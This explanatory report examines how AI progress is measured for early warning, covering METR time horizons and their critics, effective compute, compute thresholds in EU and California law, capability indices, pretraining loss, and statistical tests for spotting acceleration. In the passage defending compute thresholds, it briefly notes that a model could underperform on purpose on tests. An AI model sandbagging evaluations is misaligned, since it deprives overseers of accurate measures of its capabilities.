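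The long tasks are the weakest part of the data. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If estimators tend to guess too high or too low for long projects, the error will grow with task length and change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler's result suggests that ordinary noise in the human times has little effect on the doubling time, but it can't rule out a systematic error in the estimates for tasks that nobody has timed.

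### What the hours mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. The models METR tests are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

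Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. They grouped each model's runs on each task. If the runs had been independent, with the chances of success given by METR's curve, about 60% of these groups would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. This matters for warnings because a model may reliably do a particular dangerous task well before its horizon reaches the task's length, or keep failing at it long afterwards.

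The two statisticians also checked whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, as METR's curve assumes. Using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, they estimated the difficulty of every task and the shape of the relationship between length and difficulty. Their method, item response theory, comes from the statistics of exams, where it estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together.

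The difficulty of tasks for AI rose with their length in close to a straight line overall, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's curves did, on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the old and new curves were nearly the same.

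This is a problem for anyone who reads the early part of the chart in minutes, but it has surprisingly little effect on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the axis, they got a chart almost identical to METR's. METR's straight-line assumption seems to turn its horizons into something like an ability score labelled in hours. Nguyen and Fithian think such a score may be valuable, but that it should not be called a time horizon if the true relationship is not straight.

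The agreement may not hold beyond about 30 hours, where their data stop, and they see no reason in advance why longer tasks should continue the pattern. The 40-hour working week, which Rein suggested as a point of much greater concern, is beyond that range. If difficulty barely rises between 30 and 100 hours, models could pass the 40-hour mark very quickly, but if it rises steeply, they could stay below it for longer than the trend implies.

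Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, and so would not accept the ability score as a solution either. A statistician has to choose a curve to turn percentages into units of ability. On the usual curve, rises from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each count as one unit, but other curves fit the results about as well and give different units. Lewis calculates that a model's time horizon is roughly ten raised to a multiple of its total score on METR's tasks. A steady rise in the score therefore appears as an exponential rise in the horizon, so whether AI seems to be improving steadily or explosively depends on which measure is plotted.

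Lewis describes two gaps, one between a test score and the skill the test is meant to measure, and another between that skill and being good at the job. The connections across these gaps can be loose and still support a ranking, but both must be nearly exact to support a claim about how fast AI improves. Lewis compares this to football, where great players run only a little faster and kick only a little harder than average professionals, and nobody could work out from Zinedine Zidane's sprint times how much better he was.

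A statement like "AI capabilities double every 3.6 months" therefore has no clear meaning. A forecast of when AI will manage software tasks of a given length avoids this problem, but is useful only if the tasks in METR's set resemble the ones that matter.

### Benchmark hours and company hours

METR itself is fairly strict about how far its time horizons apply to real jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score them. Most jobs require dealing with other people and knowing things that nobody has written down. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do an experienced employee's day of work. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

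METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph* for Transformer, argued in a reply to readers there that the other fields are not independent support because the tests share the same faults. Many rely on guesses of how long humans take, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. If he is right about the training, it would affect the trend as well as the lengths, because newer models would have had more practice at this kind of test.

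The same caution applies when other researchers use the method. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied it to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found the method useful for ranking models. The paper treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the people and problems chosen, not as constants that describe a model.

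The most direct challenge comes from data on AI's performance in real work at the companies that build it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data published by OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. These extrapolations convert a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index into a time horizon. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. When Naam used the extrapolated frontier for 1 September (26.7 hours), the ratios were 133 and 177.

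Those last ratios imply that the companies' own 80% horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated figure was therefore a very poor description of a researcher's working day.

But 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement, and it looks too high. In November, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours at *50%* success for public models on its new tasks. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, as in the earlier example, it would be a little under seven hours. That is still a very large ratio, about 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that Naam's smaller ratios are closer to the truth and that much of the excess in the larger ones comes from the extrapolation.

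Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that nobody could do, which Naam lists among the objections to the comparison. The effect can be large. Suppose that 15% of the requests the model in the example gets at work are impossible, whatever their length, because the instructions are contradictory or the necessary data don't exist. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model must succeed on 94% of the others, which it can do only on tasks of up to seven and a half minutes. Its 80% horizon therefore falls from 30 minutes to seven and a half, even though the model hasn't changed. The 50% horizon would fall much less, from two hours to 84 minutes.

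Naam's other finding is a bigger problem for METR's trend than the length of the gap. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, horizons grow at different rates on benchmarks and in real work, and the doubling time that METR measures does not apply to the research that would speed up AI development. Four months at one company is a short record, particularly for an 80% horizon, which a few hopeless requests can distort. But the argument depends on this kind of evidence, which METR's chart can't provide.

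METR has started to test models on less well-defined tasks. In November it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks bear on the automation of AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running and judging the arguments for them.

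### Ranking, rate and length

The ranking of models is the most reliable information that time horizons provide. It doesn't depend on accurate human times or equal steps, and it barely changed when Nguyen and Fithian used a different curve. But it can't separate models that are close together at the top of the current range, where the margins of error are widest, and it holds only for the kind of work that METR tests.

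The data also support a limited comparison of rates. Dividing the doubling time since 2019 by the recent one gives 1.8 with METR's original tasks, 2.2 with the January set and 1.8 with the November figure. On software tasks with checkable answers, horizons have recently been doubling about twice as fast as their long-run average. An untested bias in the human times for long tasks could change this, and so could heavier training on similar tasks. The comparison also covers only past growth. METR originally preferred an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, later found four reasonable curves that fit the newer data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

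The length in hours is the least reliable of the three. It could be off by a factor of two on METR's own tasks and by a factor of 30 or more on work inside a company. METR also says that a horizon can't be converted directly into how much faster people work with AI, and that estimating this speedup would take much richer data, such as screen recordings.

How much these errors matter for a warning depends on how many months they shift the date when AI reaches a given task length. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts it by a little over four months. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would put real research about 18 months behind the benchmark. If that lag stayed constant, policymakers could just add it to the date. But if AI's horizon in real research doubled every seven months, the same five doublings would take almost three years. To know whether the lag is closer to 18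 months or three years, policymakers would need companies to keep publishing horizons for the same kinds of internal work, at 50% as well as 80% success.

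## Effective compute, capability indices and pretraining loss

METR can only measure time horizons after timing people on the tasks, which gets slow and expensive when the tasks take days. Other common measures of progress don't require timing anyone. Effective compute measures what a developer puts into training a model. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a capabilities index combines the finished model's scores on many tests. These measures often disagree about how fast AI is improving, so whether people see a warning can depend on which measure they watch.

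### Effective compute

A developer can train a better model by using more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations, or by finding methods that get more out of each operation. Effective compute multiplies the two:

*effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date*

Effective compute is measured in operations at the efficiency of a reference date. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026, and methods have become six times as efficient since 2025, the model's effective compute is 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations at 2025 efficiency. A developer using 2025 methods would need that many operations to train an equally good model.

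Developers can count operations, but they have to estimate the gain in efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with a capability score that they calculated from each model's results on many tests. They assumed that the score *C* depends on training compute *F* as follows:

*C = k ln(F) + b*

Here *k* describes how much extra compute helps, and *b* describes the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* is 0.168, an average from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since models of the same generation share their methods and data. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year's rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year.

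The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold gain per year, using LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, an assumption that Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

Their results also imply a growth rate for training compute. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year, and better methods explain roughly 0.3 of that. The remaining 0.25 would take about 4.5 times as much training compute each year, which implies that effective compute would be growing about 27-fold a year. Other estimates are lower. Anthropic's example baseline is ninefold growth in effective compute a year, so if efficiency grows sixfold, training compute grows by a factor of only 1.5. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60%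 to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. Combined with the sixfold efficiency gain, this implies that training compute grows by a factor of at most about 1.6 to 3.3 a year.

### Scheduling tests by effective compute

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. If effective compute grows 27-fold a year, it quadruples in five months and doubles in two and a half. If it grows ninefold a year, quadrupling takes nearly eight months and doubling takes nearly four.

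With a fixed multiple, tests come closer together when progress speeds up, even if no one has noticed the acceleration. But the developer has to calculate effective compute correctly, including improvements made after the main training run.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much these improvements can matter. When Anthropic released it in June 2024, the company reported that it was more capable than Claude 3 Opus but had not reached the fourfold trigger. This is consistent with the scores from Ho and colleagues, in which it is 0.14 above Claude 3 Opus, equivalent to about 2.3 times as much compute. An updated version in October scored 0.30 above Claude 3 Opus, equivalent to about six times as much compute. The conversion is rough because it relies on the LLaMA models, but it suggests that a few months of further work on a model could be enough to pass the trigger.

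Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold trigger and added a second one for six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since dropped the multiples, and Anthropic now schedules its risk reports every three to six months instead.

A calendar is simpler and much easier for outsiders to check, but the time between reports doesn't shorten when AI progress speeds up. If effective compute grows 27-fold a year, it rises about fivefold between two reports six months apart. If it started doubling twice as often, it would rise 27-fold over the same six months.

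### How a fixed compute line ages

Several laws set their thresholds by training compute, without adjusting for efficiency. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose legislators draw the line at 10²⁶ operations, and that this is just enough to produce some dangerous ability. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer needs only 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations for the same ability after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The requirement falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in a little over 15 months. To keep the line at the same ability, legislators would have to divide it by six every year.

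The uncertainty about efficiency affects the timing. The tenfold fall would take 20 months at the rate from LLaMA 2 and nine months at the rate from LLaMA 3.1. Either way, a legislature that takes two years to amend a law would be too late.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of the models had needed far fewer operations than that, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

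Some of the world's most capable models therefore fell below a legal threshold meant to identify such models, though a developer with at least one model above the threshold still has duties under California's law. The disclosure also shows how little outsiders knew about the quantity these laws depend on, since public estimates had generally been too high.

Besides efficiency gains, other techniques can keep a capable model below a compute threshold. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model's training total doesn't include the compute used to train the large one, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate. Developers can also have a model use more compute for reasoning each time it answers. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely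 assumed new capabilities would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to alternatives such as this extra reasoning.

The main defence of compute lines is that they are a cheap first filter. A regulator can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days), do 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate requires no dangerous test, and the model can't lower it by underperforming on purpose. A compute line also spares small companies and universities the cost of testing models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

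This defence works as long as the only result of crossing the line is real tests. A false alarm then leads to some unnecessary testing, while a missed alarm means that nobody looks at the model, so the line should be low. The EU's line is lower than California's, which makes it better suited as a first filter. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, so the law can cover some of the cases that compute misses.

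### Capability indices

A capability index is based on what finished models can do, so it counts improvements from any source. But no single test stays useful long enough to track progress over many years. GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score 0% on a very hard mathematics test, although GPT-2 is much more capable, and two recent models would both get nearly everything right on an easy test from 2019. Models released years apart often have no useful test results in common.

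Item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian used to estimate the difficulty of METR's tasks, offers a way to connect them. Ho and colleagues used a similar formula for whole benchmarks:

*score = σ(α(C − D))*

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

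Here is an invented example with α set to 1 for every test:

| Model | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 88% | 50% | not tested |
| 2024 model | not tested | 73% | 27% |
| 2025 model | not tested | not tested | 73% |

The 2023 model scores 50% on the middle test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which we set to 0. The 2024 model scores 73% on the same test, which puts its capability one unit above the test's difficulty, at 1. It scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability, at 2. The 2025 model's capability is one unit above the hard test's difficulty, at 3. The 2025 model is therefore three units better than the 2023 model, although the two have never taken the same test, and it would score about 95% on the middle test.

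With real data, every score has some error and the slope α differs between tests, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would fit the data equally well, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also set its slope to one.

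Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. At five points per doubling, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months at the faster rate and every ten months at the slower one.

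Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes the AECI as using the same method, with results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks added. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

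A company's own index has the advantage of including models nobody outside can test. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Kaplan's post mentions an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model available to the public. At the pace Anthropic measured up to Claude Opus 4.6, about 13.6 points a year, that gap is about six months of progress, so someone who tracks only released models would have that much less warning.

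The single number hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some Google models showed the opposite pattern. The index could therefore rise slowly while a model improves very fast at one dangerous skill, such as hacking. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

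The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Item response theory normally uses results on individual questions, but Ho and colleagues had only average scores for many benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though no model's abilities had changed. Developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks. The newest and hardest benchmarks, which matter most for an early warning, have the least reliable difficulty estimates because hardly any model has scored well on them yet.

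### Pretraining loss

Language models first learn by predicting text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

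Perplexity is another way to state the loss, calculated as e raised to the loss. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a loss of 0.902 is a perplexity of about 2.46. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If so, loss directly tracks the main source of progress. Measuring it also requires no tasks, human completion times or grading, and it keeps falling after a model has mastered a test. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

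Loss does not include the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and act as assistants. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used to show how much this matters:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
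| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The models with almost the same loss differ by up to 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities, but not a maximum. Radar Digital notes that the AECI scores come from different testing setups, so small differences may mean little, but 22 points is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's scale.

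Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. A developer that estimated effective compute from pretraining loss would get about the same figure for all three. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.41 above the original 3.5, a gain equivalent to about eleven times as much compute. A rule to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute could have required new tests or none, depending on how the developer calculated it.

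Companies' losses are difficult to compare because they are measured differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, and the model with more tokens looks much better. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies also use different text. OpenAI measured its losses on its own code, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

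Even the shape of the loss curve can be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of dividing text that it adopted with GPT-4o. OpenAI also measured loss on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the curve's shape, and thinks that loss is a useful measure of pretraining but a poor measure of AI progress as a whole. By his reading, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though anybody who remembers using both models will find it hard to believe that AI made no progress in that time.

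### Acceleration depends on the scale

Progress can appear to accelerate on one measure but not on another, even when both rank models in the same order. In this invented example, the best model gains ten index points a year, and every five points doubles the time horizon, as was roughly the case when Epoch launched its index. The models also take a test whose difficulty equals an index score of 155.

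| Year | Index score | Time horizon | Score on one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 hour | 5% |
| 1 | 150 (+10) | 4 hours (+3) | 27% (+22) |
| 2 | 160 (+10) | 16 hours (+12) | 73% (+46) |
| 3 | 170 (+10) | 64 hours (+48) | 95% (+22) |

Progress is steady on the index, accelerates sharply on the time horizon in hours, and speeds up and then slows down on the test. All three columns accurately describe the same models. If we measure the time horizon in doublings instead of hours, its progress is also steady, at two doublings a year.

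This is why METR and Epoch AI usually plot the logarithm of the time horizon. That's a sensible convention, but an employer, for example, could reasonably care about the number of hours instead, because each hour of work that AI can do saves them money. Measured in hours, progress accelerates rapidly even if the doubling time stays the same.

The index involves this choice too. Epoch AI describes it as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But Lewis's objection to equal steps still applies, because they come from the formula Epoch chose. A different formula could make the same steady progress look like acceleration.

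Pretraining loss tends to have the opposite bias. Each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, loss usually falls by less than the time before, so the loss curve flattens even when effective compute grows steadily. An accelerating fall in loss is therefore harder to dismiss as an effect of the measurement scale than an acceleration measured in hours.

The measures also disagree in real data. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024 was 90% on its index but 40% on METR's time horizon. The percentages would have matched if five index points had always equalled one doubling of the time horizon and both measures had covered the same models. A regulator who had promised to act if progress sped up by 50% would have acted based on Epoch's index but not based on METR's time horizon.

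Whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the kind of task as well as the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. It found none in an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, though it also had only about a year of earlier results with which to detect a change.

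Pretraining loss and capability measures also differ in when they show progress speeding up. Reasoning models made the ECI rise much faster from 2024, but OpenAI's loss barely moved, so an observer with only the loss curve would have missed the change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss began to fall about seven times as fast in 2026 as before. Measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much, and an observer with only a capabilities index could easily have missed the size of that change.

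## Telling a real acceleration from noise

Models never land exactly on a trend line, so an acceleration usually first appears as one model with a surprisingly high score. If the slope has changed for good, capability now doubles faster and later models will move further and further above the old line. If the jump was a one-off, progress will continue at the old pace from a higher starting point. If the model was just lucky, because it happened to suit the tests or had a good run on them, its successors will be back on the old line.

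Suppose capability has been doubling every seven months, and the trend line is now four doublings short of a dangerous level. A new model scores one doubling above the line. If the slope has changed, suppose the doubling time has fallen to 3.5 months.

| Cause of the high score | Distance above the old line 7 months later | 14 months later | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of slope | 2 doublings | 3 doublings | 10.5 months |
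| One-off jump | 1 doubling | 1 doubling | 21 months |
| Lucky model | none | none | 28 months |

The same score is consistent with a warning time of ten and a half months or of more than two years, and only results from later models can show which is right.

Among 20 models on an unchanged trend, there is a 37% chance that at least one will score two standard deviations or more above the line by luck. Charts of the frontier overrepresent these lucky scores, because they usually include a model only if it beats every earlier one, and a model with an unlucky score often won't.

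### Fitting a line that bends

The usual test for a change of slope is a two-segment or "hinge" fit:

*y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ)*

Here *y* is the measured capability on a scale where steady progress is a straight line, such as the logarithm of the time horizon. The old slope is *b*, the break date is τ, and *c* is the extra slope after the break. A computer finds the values that best fit the data. The analyst then compares *c* with its standard error, the typical error in the estimate from random scatter. If nothing has changed, *c* will be more than two standard errors from zero only about 5% of the time.

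The 5% applies only if the analyst chose the break date before looking at the data. In practice, people see a chart that seems to bend and look for the date where it bends most. If they tried ten dates and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false discovery would be 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Statisticians compensate by using a higher threshold, which in common cases is nearer three standard errors than two.

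### How long confirmation takes

Suppose the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5, and a new frontier model appears every 1.5 months. The slope rises from 1/7 of a doubling per month to 2/7, an increase of 1/7, or 0.143. The scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so about two thirds of the models fall within a factor of 1.4 of the line.

To make the task easy, suppose we know the old slope and the break date exactly. We fit a straight line to the models released since the break and compare its slope with the old one. The standard error of the new slope is

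*σ / (Δ √(n(n² − 1)/12))*

where σ is the scatter, Δ is the number of months between models, and *n* is the number of models. With six models the standard error is 0.080, so the extra slope is only 1.8 standard errors. With seven it is 0.063, and the extra slope is 2.3 standard errors. Seven models take nine months to arrive, during which capability rises by 2.6 doublings, or about sixfold. Even then, scatter would leave the result below two standard errors about four times in ten.

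The wait depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Models | Wait | Rise in capability during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 9 months | 6-fold |
| Scatter of a quarter of a doubling | 5 | 6 months | 3-fold |
| Scatter of a whole doubling | 11 | 15 months | 20-fold |
| A model every 0.75 months | 11 | 7.5 months | 4-fold |
| A model every 3 months | 5 | 12 months | 11-fold |
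| Doubling time falls only to 5 months | 12 | 16.5 months | 10-fold |
| Bar of three standard errors | 9 | 12 months | 11-fold |

Halving the scatter brings the warning three months earlier, while doubling the number of models brings it only one and a half months earlier. It is therefore probably better to spend money on more precise tests before testing more models.

A scatter of half a doubling may be too low for the newest models. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, and ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens such intervals by 14%. Models tested on the same tasks share some of this error, which moves the whole line up or down without adding to the scatter around it. But if most of the error is not shared, the 15-month row is more realistic than the nine-month row.

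We can get an answer sooner by assuming that there was no jump. If we force the new line to start where the old one ended, as the hinge fit does, five models over six months are enough. But if there was actually a jump of one doubling and no change of slope, this analysis would typically give a doubling time of 2.7 months, and we would announce an even larger acceleration than the one in the example.

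Ho and colleagues tested a faster kind of alarm on simulated benchmark scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. Their program estimated from the data when the pace changed, and raised an alarm if the slope after that date exceeded the slope before it by a set factor. With moderate noise, it detected the acceleration within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, a fourfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

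This alarm is fast because it checks only whether the estimated slope is high enough, not whether scatter could explain it. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the program raised false alarms 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

Suppose the chance that progress has really accelerated is 10%, and the alarm never misses a real acceleration. Out of 100 situations, there will be 10 correct alarms and 34 false ones, so an alarm means a 23% chance of a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, together with other evidence. For someone who thinks a missed alarm is nine times as harmful as a false one, 23% is more than enough to justify a response. Someone who thinks the two are equally harmful should wait for more data.

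### Reasoning models and the break of 2024

Ho and colleagues also ran their program on real benchmark scores. It dated the break to April 2024, when growth in the best score rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That 1.95-fold increase is just below their twofold threshold, so applying the threshold strictly would have missed what is now probably the best-documented acceleration in AI.

The date is odd too, because the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The hinge fit may explain this, because its two segments have to meet. If there was a jump in September, the steeper segment has to start earlier to reach the higher level in time. At these slopes, a jump of 0.14 units would move the estimated break five months earlier. A break date from a hinge fit is therefore poor evidence about what caused the break.

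Epoch AI's April 2026 study used a method that allows for jumps. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures of capability. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on models released over the next six months, added one more model to the fitting data, and repeated.

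On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Epoch got similar results when it used only the main numbered releases of three large developers, and when it filled in the days between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress. It also checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve predicted best.

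This is strong evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about how it will continue. On individual measures, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The three measures are also not independent. Epoch built its mathematics index largely from tests that also count towards the ECI, and all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

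METR did not confirm its early hints of a faster trend with its larger set of tasks until January 2026, 16 months after the first reasoning models, or about four doublings at the new pace. Researchers were right to call the early evidence weak. But anyone who waited for the stronger evidence before starting a year of preparation would have prepared for models that were already out of date.

An apparent acceleration across the industry may come from a single company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break is visible in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast as before and overtook the others. Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025. By this account, each company sped up once, and the frontier did not become four times as fast. A regulator who watches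 only the best score in the industry could mistake a change of leader for an acceleration, or miss an acceleration at a company that is still behind.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year on the company's index, the AECI. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead.

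Anthropic calculated how much progress had sped up using two different break dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The data are nearly the same in both cases, but with the later break the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview itself. The data are not yet good enough to estimate a slope, because moving the break by one model more than doubles the result.

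Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations for Mythos Preview's result. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up, since its models had been behind on Epoch's index. When others converted the score to Epoch's scale and compared it with models from other companies, Mythos Preview was roughly on the industry's trend. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring future progress forward without making it faster. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so Todd thought it might be about five times as large. Todd found these explanations the most plausible, but did not rule out that AI had learned general skills for long tasks or was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

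Todd also listed what to watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend and whether Mythos Preview would reach a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success. This is a good way to handle an early signal because it fixes the test before anybody knows the result, which avoids the problem of searching for a break.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old line, which is within the margin of error. An observer could easily have concluded that the alarm was false.

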